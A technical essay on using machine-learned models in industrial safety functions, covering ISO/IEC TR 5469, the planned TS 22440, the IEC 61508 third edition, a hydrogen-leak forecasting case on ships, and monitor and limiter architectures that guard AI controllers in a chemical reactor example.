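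CENELEC lists four problems with using AI in the running software: incomplete training data, unknown test coverage, the difficulty of checking that a model has learned the right function, and adversarial attacks on models that lack an understanding of causes. It is not yet confident that anyone can solve them, even with techniques now in development. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and Adelard's study list much the same problems.

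The draft still describes what a developer would have to do to use machine learning in a function with a SIL. The developer would develop the model's code and training algorithm by the ordinary rules, then add measures to ensure the integrity of the training and its result. The draft does not specify those measures in enough detail for an assessor to apply them. Consultation on the draft ran until June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

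### A worked case: hydrogen leaks on ships

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen from the shore. The system uses AI to prevent accidents but keeps it out of the safety function. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air, and a leak can build up in the enclosed space around the ship's tank connections. An automatic emergency shutdown closes valves and stops pumps when the concentration reaches that limit. Shutdowns are costly, so operators would like enough warning to avoid them, but ordinary sensors show only the present concentration, and a detailed simulation of the spreading gas takes hours.

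The shutdown system has its own sensors, valves and conventional logic solver, and is meant to meet the required SIL without AI. The AI system receives copies of the sensor readings. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range for each prediction, then forecasts how the hydrogen will spread. If the forecast concentration approaches 4%, a display recommends measures such as slower filling or more ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them. The AI cannot act on its own. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469 this is usage level D, the level furthest from the safety function.

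The team had data from 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released into a channel 5.8 metres long. In tests with leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second, the estimated leak rate was wrong by 0.052 grams per second on average. The forecasting model's average error was 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen concentration when the team gave it the true leak rate, and 2.5 points when they gave it the estimate, which is all a real ship would have.

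Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.8 points with the sensors' accuracy of one point and consider the model nearly as accurate as the measurements allow. But an average error of 2.5 points is large compared with a shutdown limit of 4%. Errors near the limit may be smaller, since the test readings averaged about 10% hydrogen. An operator would need to know how often the system warns in time and how often it gives false alarms, and an average error doesn't measure either.

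The uncertainty ranges meant to contain 95% of the readings contained 99%, and those meant to contain half contained 88%. Ranges that are too wide are safer than ranges that are too narrow, but the 95% ranges averaged 12.8 percentage points wide, which can easily include both harmless and flammable concentrations.

The most serious error was that the networks severely underestimated leaks above 1.0 grams per second, and the training data contained few above 0.8. Underestimating a leak also makes the forecast concentration too low, so the operator gets the most misleading advice when the leak is worst. If the AI controlled the shutdown, this error could cause an explosion. In the proposed design, the operator loses the early warning, but the shutdown still acts when the sensor readings reach 4%.

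The team gives this as a reason to limit the AI to an advisory role. It also argues more generally that models trained on data cannot meet the extremely low failure rates that safety functions usually require. The study is a proof of concept, and the models would need retraining for a real ship's compartment, with its obstructions and active ventilation. The components meant to catch bad inputs and unusual model behaviour have not yet been built. The team tested the models on recorded data, not with operators, so the results do not show that the advice would prevent any shutdowns.

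### Hazards that a fixed limit misses

One objection to excluding AI is that some hazards have no simple warning sign; for example, no single measurement distinguishes a kneeling worker from a stack of boxes. Becker and colleagues note that models trained on data can outperform conventional software at recognising objects, and that AI-based collision avoidance could let companies use automated vehicles more widely.

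Supporters of exclusion can reply that a safety function often does not need to recognise the hazard. A light barrier stops a machine when anything interrupts the beam, whether it is a worker or a box. Unnecessary stops reduce production, but nobody gets hurt. This reply is stronger in process plants, where most dangerous conditions eventually appear as a high pressure, temperature, level or gas concentration.

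However, they may appear too late. The process safety time is the time between a failure and the resulting accident if the safety function does nothing. Suppose the reactor's pressure passes the limit one minute before the vessel would burst, and the feed valve closes in 20 seconds. Although the valve closes within that minute, cutting off the feed will not stop the runaway if the vessel already holds a lot of unreacted material. A model that detected the problem ten minutes earlier might have prevented the runaway.

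Engineers can deal with this by conventional means. They can lower the pressure limit and accept more spurious trips, add the feed more slowly so that unreacted material does not accumulate, or install a relief system large enough for a full runaway. These measures cost money or reduce output, but nobody has to estimate how often a trained model fails. If none of them is practical, a strict rule against AI forces the owner to either abandon the process or accept the risk. The case for excluding AI is weakest in that situation, because an imperfect model might be better than no protection.

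### AI control and the number of demands

An AI controller outside the trip can still affect how often the trip has to work. If the controller caused a demand every year instead of every ten years, the owner would need a PFD of about 2.2×10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 range, to restore the original risk. By the PFD formula, that would mean testing the existing trip about every five weeks instead of once a year.

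The best reply is that demands are much easier to observe than a model's hidden failures, because every demand the trip handles leaves a record. If the true rate were still one in ten years, the chance of three or more demands in two years would be about 1 in 900, so an owner who saw three would have good reason to suspect the controller. The owner could also assume a high demand rate when setting the SIL and relax that assumption only after years of experience.

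Keeping AI out of the safety function does not cover every case, because an AI controller could still create new kinds of demand on it. Engineers choose the pressure limit and the valve based on how fast they expect the pressure to rise. If the controller found a way to run the reactor that was more productive but made a runaway develop twice as fast, the trip might act correctly and still be too late. The owner would have to restrict the controller to conditions the hazard assessment covered, using limits the controller cannot change.

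The hydrogen system is supposed to have the opposite effect, reducing demands by helping operators avoid shutdowns. Under a strict exclusion policy, the owner would welcome fewer demands but not count on them. If the owner accepted a less reliable shutdown system because they expected the AI to halve the number of demands, safety would depend on the AI.

### Advice that operators come to rely on

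An advisory system can also affect safety through the people who use it. An operator who would have slowed the filling as soon as the hydrogen concentration rose might now wait, because the system forecasts that it will level off at 3%. Less experienced staff are the least able to notice that a confident forecast is wrong. In *AI and Process Safety*, Frank found errors and omissions when he asked AI for help with process safety questions, and he urged caution, especially for less experienced staff.

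Calling a system advisory does not necessarily exempt it from IEC 61508 either. Sovrano and Masetti write that the standard can apply to decision-support tools whose errors may affect safety.

Flehmig and colleagues reply that the shutdown works whatever the operator believes. They would involve operators in developing the system, train them to interpret uncertainty, and have them take precautions when a forecast is very uncertain. This advice is sound, but it would not help when a forecast is wrong but looks certain.

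The independent shutdown is a good answer as long as the risk assessment does not also rely on the operators. In many plants it does, counting an operator's response to an alarm as one of the protections that reduce risk before the SIS has to act. Suppose the assessment assumes that operators deal with nine alarms in ten, and that reliance on AI forecasts reduces this to eight in ten. The shutdown system then faces twice as many demands, although nobody has changed the alarm or the shutdown. To prevent this, the owner could keep the conventional alarm at a fixed concentration and require operators to respond to it whatever the forecast shows.

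## Extend the functional safety standards to cover AI

An owner who wants a trained model in the reactor trip, despite the case against it, needs rules that an assessor can check it against. ISO and IEC are trying to write those rules by extending the existing standards. They first published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which grades AI applications and collects methods for handling them. Their committees are now writing a specification with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 depends on it.

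### Technology classes and usage levels

Under TR 5469, developers grade an application on two scales, one of which is technology class. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a technology is Class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is Class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is Class III if the standards do not fit and nobody can identify methods that fill the gap.

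One component can contain elements of several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network are Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The class also depends on how a model's parameters were set. A linear formula is Class I if an engineer chose its coefficients, and a model with machine-learned parameters can be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them.

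The technical report also describes a way to use machine learning without installing the trained model. Suppose training reveals that the best early sign of a runaway is a rise in temperature while the coolant flow stays constant. If a chemist can confirm the reason, an engineer can program that relationship into the logic solver as a rule, and assessors can treat it like any other.

The usage level depends on what the AI does. The table gives the six levels, each with an example from the reactor.

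| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A trained model shuts off the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, where it cannot make decisions automatically | A trained model reports that a transmitter may be faulty |
| B1 | Development tool only, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the program for the trip |
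| B2 | Development tool only, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the program for an alarm that leaves the decision to the operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A trained model controls feed and cooling, which changes how often the trip faces a demand |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A trained model forecasts catalyst life on a separate computer |

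B1 and B2 differ in what the finished function can do, regardless of how much the tool contributed. Read literally, the definitions put an AI tool that only checks the trip's specification for contradictions at B1, the same level as a tool that writes the whole program, although a finer distinction would help.

The technical report then combines the two scales. Developers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards to Class I technology at any usage level, and to any technology at level D, since technology at level D cannot affect the safety function. For Class II technology at levels A1 to C, they have to assemble a suitable set of requirements for that level, using the existing concepts and the methods the report reviews. For Class III technology at those levels, no suitable set was known when ISO and IEC published the report.

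At levels A1 to C, training must also end before installation; a model may continue learning only at level D. A later chapter is less strict and advises very careful consideration before using a self-adapting system at levels A to C. This inconsistency matters little in a report that sets no requirements, but a specification would have to resolve it.

### Two versions of the reactor

Suppose one version of the reactor has a trained model in the trip instead of a fixed pressure limit. Another version keeps the fixed pressure limit in the trip and uses a trained model to control the feed and cooling.

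The trained trip is at level A1 because the model decides when to shut off the feed, but its class is harder to settle. A developer could argue that it is Class II because simulated runaways have objectively right answers and the model has few inputs. An assessor could argue that it is Class III because nobody has a complete list of the ways the reactor can run away, or an accepted method for showing that the model misses fewer than 8 runaways in 1,000.

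The definition of Class II does not help engineers agree on a model's class. It requires methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, so a developer must already have those methods to place a model in Class II, even though the classification was meant to help find them. The class may also depend on the SIL, because a higher level demands more risk reduction. The same model could be Class II in a SIL 1 function and Class III in a SIL 3 function. Agreement is easiest for very simple models. If a model used four rounded readings and engineers tested every combination, they would have a good argument for Class I.

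The AI controller is at level C, since the report gives a change in the demand rate as an example of an indirect effect. If the controller is a large neural network in Class III, the table lists no suitable methods for it, even with a conventional SIL 2 trip in place.

The owner would therefore prefer to place the controller at level D. Running it on a separate computer would not justify that, because the controller would still affect the demands on the trip. Fixed limits on feed and temperature might be enough if the hazard assessment already assumed the worst that the controller could do within them.

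Specialists can easily disagree about whether a system belongs at level C or level D. Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen warning system at level D, but it is meant to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which would put it at level C by the report's example.

Level C also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The reactor's owner could keep the fixed trip at its full SIL 2 and add a trained model that shuts off the feed earlier. The owner would benefit from early detection without claiming any credit for it, but would have more spurious trips.

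### From data to acceptance criteria

TR 5469 describes a procedure, the three-stage realization principle, for technology that existing standards do not fully cover. It treats an AI system as a sequence of data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training) and processing (which includes computing an output from live readings). For each stage, developers name the properties they want, identify the topics that are relevant to those properties, choose methods that address the topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. The result for the trained trip might look like this.

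| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The records cover every known cause of a runaway | Compare the records with the hazard assessment and simulate what is missing | At least 500 runaways for each cause |
| Knowledge induction | Small changes in training do not change the model's decisions | Retrain the model 20 times with the records in different orders | All 20 versions catch the same test runaways |
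| Processing | The installed system responds in time | Replay recorded runaways through the installed system | The feed valve closes at least five minutes before the pressure limit |

This is more useful than a general demand for good data, because an assessor can check each criterion. But the procedure doesn't show that 500 runaways for each cause and 20 consistent versions are enough to keep misses below 8 in 1,000, since all 20 versions could miss the same contaminated feed.

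According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers must make that connection in an overall acceptance argument, which must be consistent with a general principle of tolerable risk. One such principle requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

GAMAB could give a different answer from the usual SIL calculation. Suppose the fixed pressure trip acts too late in one runaway out of 50, while a trained model would miss one in 100 and catch the rest early. Including hardware failures, the fixed trip fails to prevent about 2.2% of accidents and the trained trip about 1.2%. The fixed trip still has the SIL 2 rating, despite performing worse, because its PFD calculation leaves out the runaways on which it acts too late. An owner who relied on this comparison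 would still have to show that the model's 1% miss rate was right.

Under this procedure, developers identify and confirm the acceptance criteria during development, so the owner needs separate checks for drift once the reactor is running.

### Annex A and the conventional techniques

Annex A assesses the software techniques in IEC 61508-3. It officially covers Class I elements, and Annex B gives examples for Class II, but many of the comments in Annex A are about trained models. Annex A usually rates a technique "applicable", which often means only that a developer can carry it out.

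In equivalence class testing, for example, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tries a few from each group. The fixed trip needs only two groups, pressures above the limit and pressures below it. For a trained trip, one group might be all runaways caused by pump failure. But a neural network may not treat them all alike, so catching three pump failures is weak evidence that it will catch a fourth. The annex lists the technique as applicable without mentioning this limitation.

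At least one entry in the annex seems too pessimistic. It lists stateless software design, in which a program keeps little or no memory of earlier inputs, as inappropriate for AI, but a reactor model that computes its estimate only from the current readings is stateless.

The guidance on modifications is more practical. The annex recommends that developers plan for foreseeable changes during development by writing down which events would trigger a change to the model and how they would respond. The reactor's owner could list a new catalyst, a replaced transmitter and a fouled cooling jacket, and specify the tests that a retrained model must pass after each. Revalidation would be no cheaper, but the owner would know its cost before buying the model.

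The annex also distinguishes tools for training from tools that run the finished model. Developers often train with commercial or open-source software that no one has certified for safety. They can then convert the model into the program that runs in the plant using a different tool, such as Nvidia's TensorRT, which the annex describes as certified. Certifying that tool gives confidence that it converts the model correctly, but not that the model recognises runaways.

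The annex does not interpret the disputed row of Table A.2, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It notes only that the row is under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3, in line with the work of the ISO and IEC joint group on AI. The row for dynamic reconfiguration has the same note.

### From a report to requirements

No one can comply with TR 5469, because it contains no requirements. Ladkin explains that a technical report is purely informative, whereas a standard contains normative clauses that anyone claiming to follow it must meet. He adds that this distinction matters less outside standards work, because courts treat both kinds of IEC document as guidance on what the profession considers good practice. If the trained trip failed and people were hurt, a lawyer could ask why the owner had installed a technology for which, according to the report, no suitable methods were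 known.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the public notice of the original proposal, justifies it on the grounds that the general functional safety standards lack comprehensive requirements for AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The proposal covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. It applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and it treats machine learning in particular detail. It also discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

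The committees first planned a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. On 6 May 2024 they closed that project and replaced it with three parts, covering requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples of application (Part 3). Voting on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. As of January 2025, the public entries for Parts 1 and 2 listed no stage after their registration in May 2024. Part 1 has probably advanced since then, because the examples in Part 3 would be hard to write without draft requirements.

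Part 1 matters most to the reactor's owner because it is the part an assessor could check against. DIN, the German standards institute, opened a project in February 2025 to adopt Part 1 in Germany. It describes the document as one for use together with the applicable functional safety standards, so Part 1 will not replace IEC 61508. Part 1 will be a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or when they lack the agreement needed for a full international standard.

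### The third edition of IEC 61508

The revision of IEC 61508 has taken years. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, an October 2022 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2022) reported that a draft had gone to the national committees for comment and predicted that some of it would make people "very unhappy". The next draft went to a vote in February 2025.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1, has a new clause on AI in its scope. Under this clause, the standard applies to algorithms of "software technology class I" and, in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440, to those of class II. The clause does not list class III. A note refers readers to TR 5469 for further details, and IEC's draft of Part 4 adds definitions of the classes. A classification that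 TR 5469 presents as an example would therefore help determine where the main functional safety standard applies.

The draft leaves out class III without banning it, so it does not forbid an owner to install such a model but gives the owner no way to claim that the model conforms. In practice, this may differ little from a ban if a regulator, insurer or customer insists on conformity.

Another note allows the concept of a SIL to apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class, including class III. This is reasonable, because a processor ages the same way whatever program it runs. But a supplier could truthfully advertise hardware running a neural network as suitable for SIL 3, and a buyer might take the rating to cover the network. The draft partly guards against this by also stating that applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL.

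The status of TS 22440 in the draft is uncertain. Class II depends on its requirements, but the draft leaves it out of the normative references, the documents users need to apply the standard. That may be an oversight, or the committee may have been reluctant to list a specification that did not yet exist.

At the close of voting on the final text of Part 1 in November 2026, IEC's catalogue listed the standard as still in development and showed that the secretariat had returned the proof. The scope clause seems to have survived in some form, since IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the abstract of the final text, still lists a clarification of AI and "software technology class" among the changes to the scope. It does not give the wording, so the treatment of class II could differ from the 2025 draft.

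The final text of Part 3, on software, has a separate annex on "data driven systems", according to IEC. The phrase may not refer to machine learning, because the corresponding annex in IEC's 2025 draft covered systems that engineers configure by entering application data, such as a controller with adjustable settings.

Process plants have a further problem, because they mainly follow IEC 61511. IEC describes the current edition of Part 1 as implementing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 for the process sector. The committee undertakes to leave the current edition unchanged until its stability date, 2026, after which it can confirm, amend, replace or withdraw the text. Unless the committee revises it to match, process plants will have a sector standard based on the 2010 edition alongside a general standard with a clause on AI. The reactor's owner would then have to agree with the assessor on which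 edition governs the trained model.

### The case for shared rules

Extending the standards would give everyone on a project the same vocabulary. If the reactor's owner describes the trained trip as "A1, Class II" and the assessor replies "A1, Class III", they would know they agree about its role but disagree about the available methods. Without such terms, they could spend weeks arguing about whether the model counts as AI.

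Written requirements would also let an owner buy a trained component under contract. At present, each owner has to negotiate with the supplier over what evidence is enough. With TS 22440-1, the owner could specify conformity in the purchase order and hire an independent body to check it. IEC does not certify products itself, but other companies already certify them to IEC 61508 and could extend their work to AI.

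Extending IEC 61508 would widen these benefits, because its main purpose is to help other committees write standards for their own sectors. If it included a sound method for trained models, the committees for process plants, machinery and other sectors could adopt that method instead of each inventing their own.

Much of the standard is useful for any technology. A trained trip needs a hazard assessment, a competent team, independent assessors and control over modifications as much as a fixed trip does. The abstract of the third edition lists more detailed requirements for competence and new requirements for the independence of the people who check the work. These could be particularly valuable for AI, because an assessor with decades of experience of pressure trips may never have examined a training set.

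However, a committee can only standardise methods that exist. TS 22440-1 can require a developer to document the data, training and tests, but if no one knows how to show that a trained model misses few enough runaways, those documents will not show it either. A standard could even make things worse by giving official approval to an ineffective method. The committee for railway software chose to wait, for similar reasons.

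### Ladkin's objection about feedback

A different criticism comes from Ladkin, who works on standards and argues that TR 5469 is based on a view of AI that does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In the early 2000s, for example, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls so that a pilot could fly normally even after some control surfaces failed.

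Ladkin reads the report as describing a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it as an oracle. The model contains all the AI, while the algorithm is like an ordinary software library that engineers can check under IEC 61508. This description fits a system that makes predictions, such as one that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan.

In the F-15, however, the neural network was in the controller. A controller sends commands to the aircraft instead of making predictions, and it gets feedback on a command only through the sensors, after the aircraft has moved. If engineers treated the controller as the "algorithm" and checked it like an ordinary library, they would give the least scrutiny to the component most able to cause a crash. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not deal adequately with the safety of adaptive controllers.

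The published text of TR 5469 addresses part of Ladkin's criticism. His paper quotes wording about "an algorithm and a model" and in places refers to a draft. The Bureau of Indian Standards text instead describes an AI model and its parameters. In this version, the parameters hold the knowledge, the model computes outputs from them, and the safety of the application depends on both. This description fits a controller's neural network much better than the picture of an oracle does. The text also defines "AI model", a term for which Ladkin found no definition in the report.

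The problem of feedback remains. According to a note in the published text, the diagram of the three stages leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly integrated into decisions or that change the real-world situation.

In the reactor example, the trained trip fits the three stages well because it only has to recognise a runaway and act once. Engineers can test it by replaying recorded runaways, since nothing the model does before the trip would have changed the readings. They cannot test the AI controller that way, because its commands would have changed the later readings, for example by opening the cooling valve earlier or feeding the reactor faster. They need a simulator that responds to each command, and the quality of the evidence depends on how accurate that simulator is. Ladkin's objection is therefore more serious for AI that runs a plant than for AI inside a shutdown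 function.

The table in TR 5469 already excludes some of the systems he has in mind. The F-15's network kept adapting in flight, which the table does not permit at levels A1 to C. But a controller whose training ended before installation also works in a feedback loop, so the restriction does not remove the difficulty.

Ladkin proposes to judge AI models by other properties. A model's subject is precise if questions about it have definite answers, and the model is accurate if its answers agree with reality. The model is traceable if it can produce the reasoning that justifies an answer. The question of whether a reaction runs away has a definite answer, so the reactor's neural network could be accurate without being traceable. To be safe, an adaptive controller would have to be accurate on every input within its operating range. These terms clarify what engineers need to establish, but Ladkin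 leaves open how to turn them into a statement of risk, which he calls "the big question".

### What an owner could claim the day after publication

If IEC publishes the third edition in early 2027 with the 2025 scope clause unchanged, the claims the reactor's owner can make the next day will depend on the class of the trained model and on whether TS 22440-1 is available.

If the owner kept the fixed trip and used AI only to control the reactor, they could still claim SIL 2 for the trip. The hazard assessment would have to cover how the AI controller affects demands on the trip.

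The owner could also claim conformity for a trip with a Class I model under IEC 61508 alone. A linear formula with four coefficients could qualify if engineers could verify it against a written requirement. The owner would have to show that the system met every relevant requirement of the standard, and IEC suggests a safety case as one way to do this. Using a Class I model under IEC 61508 may be the most realistic way to put machine learning into a safety function for the next few years.

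A Class II model would also need TS 22440-1. If that document was still a draft, the owner could not meet the condition in the scope clause. They could cite TR 5469 as guidance they had followed, but an independent certifier would have no published AI requirements to certify against.

Once TS 22440-1 is available, suppliers will probably want to sell models with a stated systematic capability, which is IEC 61508's grade for confidence that a component is free enough of systematic faults to support a given SIL. Such a grade works for a pressure transmitter because its software does the same job everywhere. A trained model's error rate also depends on the plant, so a grade earned at one reactor might not hold at another. The buyer would have to repeat at least part of the assessment with local data.

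With a Class III model, the owner could claim a rating for the hardware but not for the function as a whole.

The claim for a Class II model could also be stronger than the evidence for it. Engineers generally cannot quantify systematic failures, but the introduction to the 2025 draft allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the target failure measure "can be considered to be achieved". The requirements for conventional software rest on long industrial experience, but there is very little experience with trained models in safety functions.

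If this convention were applied to the trained trip, the owner could claim a PFD below 0.01 without estimating how many runaways the model misses. If the model missed one in 50, the true PFD would be about 0.022, more than twice the SIL 2 limit, and the owner could still hold a SIL 2 certificate. TS 22440-1 could prevent this by requiring developers to measure the share of missed runaways, but only if there is a credible way to measure it.

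## Surround the AI with conventional protection

A trained model can take an active part in running or protecting a plant if simpler equipment stops its mistakes from causing harm. Engineers who take this approach assume the model will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to catch its errors, rather than trying to prove the model reliable. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, favour this approach because a model restricted enough to be proved safe may lose the abilities that made it worth using.

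The approach is older than machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes safety monitors as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, where they reduce how much of the system needs to be highly trusted. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, a monitor that is independent enough of the trained component takes over that component's SIL, and engineers can then treat the component as not safety-related. They must first remove any cause that could make both fail together, and any way for a failure in one to spread to the other.

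### The pattern in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The Bureau of Indian Standards text prefers a system that tolerates a model's failures to one that relies only on a better model. It suggests a backup without AI, limits on what the model may do, and several models that vote. Engineers can use these measures alone or together, and Myklebust and colleagues draw them as a single chain. If a trained model controlled the reactor's feed and cooling, the chain would work like this every second:

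1. The AI function reads the sensors and proposes a feed rate and a cooling-valve position.
2. If there are several models, a voting component combines their proposals, for example by taking the middle one.
3. Limiting logic cuts back any proposal outside the permitted range.
4. A monitor checks for signs that the model is failing.
5. If the monitor finds any, a switch transfers control to the backup, which may be an ordinary controller or a device that simply shuts off the feed.

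The limiting logic is hard to design because a feed rate that is safe at the start of a batch can be dangerous an hour later. Suppose the reactor runs at 80°C, its contents decompose at 130°C, and each kilogram of unreacted feed would heat the mixture by 2°C if cooling failed. The vessel can then safely hold 25 kilograms of unreacted feed. If feed enters at 3 kilograms a minute and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, one more kilogram enters after the limiter acts, so the limiter has to act at 24. A fixed maximum feed rate would not account for how much unreacted feed has accumulated. The technical report points to methods from control theory, such as barrier functions, that identify a set of states the plant cannot leave while the limiter works. These sets are usually conservative, so they also rule out some safe operation.

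Monitoring the readings is difficult for a similar reason. A temperature and a coolant flow may each be normal even though the training data never contained that combination, and simple limits on each reading would not detect this. A second trained model might detect it, and the report allows AI in the monitor, but engineers then have to consider how independent the monitor is of the model it checks.

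A model trained to act as a trip can only shut off the feed or leave it on. The only useful limit on it is therefore a rule that shuts off the feed above a set pressure, regardless of the model's output. That rule is the old trip, so the owner keeps it and runs the model beside it.

For an AI controller, Winther and Fredriksen would have the monitor check the state of the plant instead of the model's proposals and decide in every cycle whether the model or the old controller should have control. This gives the model more freedom, because the monitor intervenes only when the plant approaches a limit. If there is also a separate safety function, they consider the AI's errors a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. But that holds only while the old controller keeps demands on the safety function rare.

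They would even let the model keep learning in service, because the protection does not depend on what it has learned. TR 5469 would not allow this for the reactor's controller.

### Separate monitoring and a human supervisor

In the TR 5469 pattern, a single supervisory component can both detect a problem and act on it, whereas Flehmig and Lundteigen separate these tasks. In the version that Myklebust and colleagues present, a monitoring component checks for unusual readings and concept drift, measures the model's performance, and produces an index of how far the model has deteriorated. A human supervisor uses these results to decide whether the model stays in use. The supervisor also controls an updating component, which retrains the model offline and verifies the new version before it replaces the old one. Flehmig and colleagues have since added an input guard, which checks the format,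 range and integrity of readings before the model receives them.

This arrangement suits slow changes. If a cooling jacket fouls over several weeks, the index gets worse, and the supervisor has time to return the reactor to conventional control and order retraining. It would not work for a runaway that bursts the vessel a minute after the pressure passes its limit, because a person would have to notice the warning, understand it and act within that minute. An automatic function therefore has to respond to the demand, as the conventional emergency shutdown does in the hydrogen system.

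### Adelard's three kinds of monitor

Adelard divides automatic monitors by what they observe. The table applies its categories to the reactor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example at the reactor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are within the range the model was built for | Disables the model if an operator enters an unlisted catalyst | The range is hard to define when many inputs interact |
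| Health | The model's internal state | Raises a warning when small changes in the readings alter the estimate sharply | It depends on the model and can share its faults |
| Behaviour | The model's outputs | Rejects a feed rate that would leave too much unreacted material | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using AI |

Engineers also need to know where each monitor should intervene. Adelard distinguishes the safe region, where the hazard analysis shows that the system causes no danger, from the effective region, where tests show the AI works. The plant's normal operating conditions should lie inside both. A new catalyst might take the reactor outside the effective region but leave it well inside the safe one, so there would be time to switch the model off. If a pump failed, the reactor might leave the safe region while its readings stayed within the effective region, and the trip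 would have to act at once.

However, the boundary of the effective region is unreliable because a trained model can fail on isolated cases well inside it. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are still being researched, and Adelard advises against relying on them heavily for now. If engineers instead confined the model to inputs they had already tested, they would lose its ability to handle new cases, which is one of the main reasons for using AI.

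Every monitor also needs a recovery plan. Adelard expects most systems to hand over to a person, because conventional equipment usually cannot do the AI's job. It warns that nothing may alert operators when an output is wrong but plausible. The reactor is an easier case than most, because an ordinary controller can run it, though less efficiently, and shutting off the feed early enough makes it safe.

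### Bloomfield and Rushby's argument

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the most complete argument for this approach. Testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a critical system, so engineers also rely on a thorough understanding of how it works. They can understand a pressure trip this well, but not a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety claim should rest on conventional components that guard the AI. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks confidence in the AI itself, and expect real systems to combine the two.

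The argument depends on having a guard that works without AI. An ordinary navigation system can keep an AI-controlled aircraft inside a permitted area, but such a guard is much harder to build for a self-driving car. A conventional program can check whether the car is too close to a pedestrian, but it usually needs AI to find the pedestrian. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never established her path. A guard that relied on the same system to detect and track her would have had the same problem.

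Conventional protection is easier to apply in process plants than in cars, because a pressure transmitter measures the dangerous quantity directly. Factories with mobile machines are more like cars in this respect. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, which is why developers want AI to detect people.

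Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the limitation system that nuclear plants put between the control system and the emergency shutdown. It keeps the plant within safe limits without stopping it, and only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. A similar layer could help the reactor's owner. If the AI controller caused trouble once a year and a limiter handled nine cases in ten by slowing the feed, the trip would face one demand every ten years, as it did before the owner installed the AI. The limiter would need only modest reliability as long as the owner did not count on it when setting the trip's SIL.

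### Two channels that can each trip the reactor

Suppose the owner keeps the fixed pressure trip and adds a trained model that can also shut off the feed. The model misses 2% of demands and the pressure trip misses 0.5%. The reactor is unprotected only when both miss the same demand.

If the misses are independent, both channels fail on 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. But if the conventional trip misses a tenth of the demands that the model misses, both fail on 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of demands, or 1 in 500. That is twenty times as often, even though each channel's own miss rate is unchanged.

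| Share of the model's misses that the conventional trip also misses | Both channels fail | Improvement over the conventional trip alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 demands | 50 times |
| 10% | 1 in 500 demands | 2.5 times |
| 25% (the most possible) | 1 in 200 demands | None |

Together, the AI and the conventional trip would reach the strict end of SIL 3 if their misses were independent, but if a tenth of the misses are common to both, the pair stays in SIL 2, which the conventional trip already achieved alone.

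Some overlap is likely, because a very fast runaway gives both channels little time, and a blocked line to a shared pressure transmitter gives both the same wrong reading. If both channels use the same feed valve and it sticks on 1 demand in 1,000, the pair will fail at least that often, so the owner would need a second valve to get the full benefit of two channels.

Engineers can remove shared equipment, but they can't easily show that the remaining misses are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider independence infeasible to validate because some situations are hard for every system. They accept that different designs usually make a system more reliable, but they don't accept that engineers can multiply the two failure probabilities.

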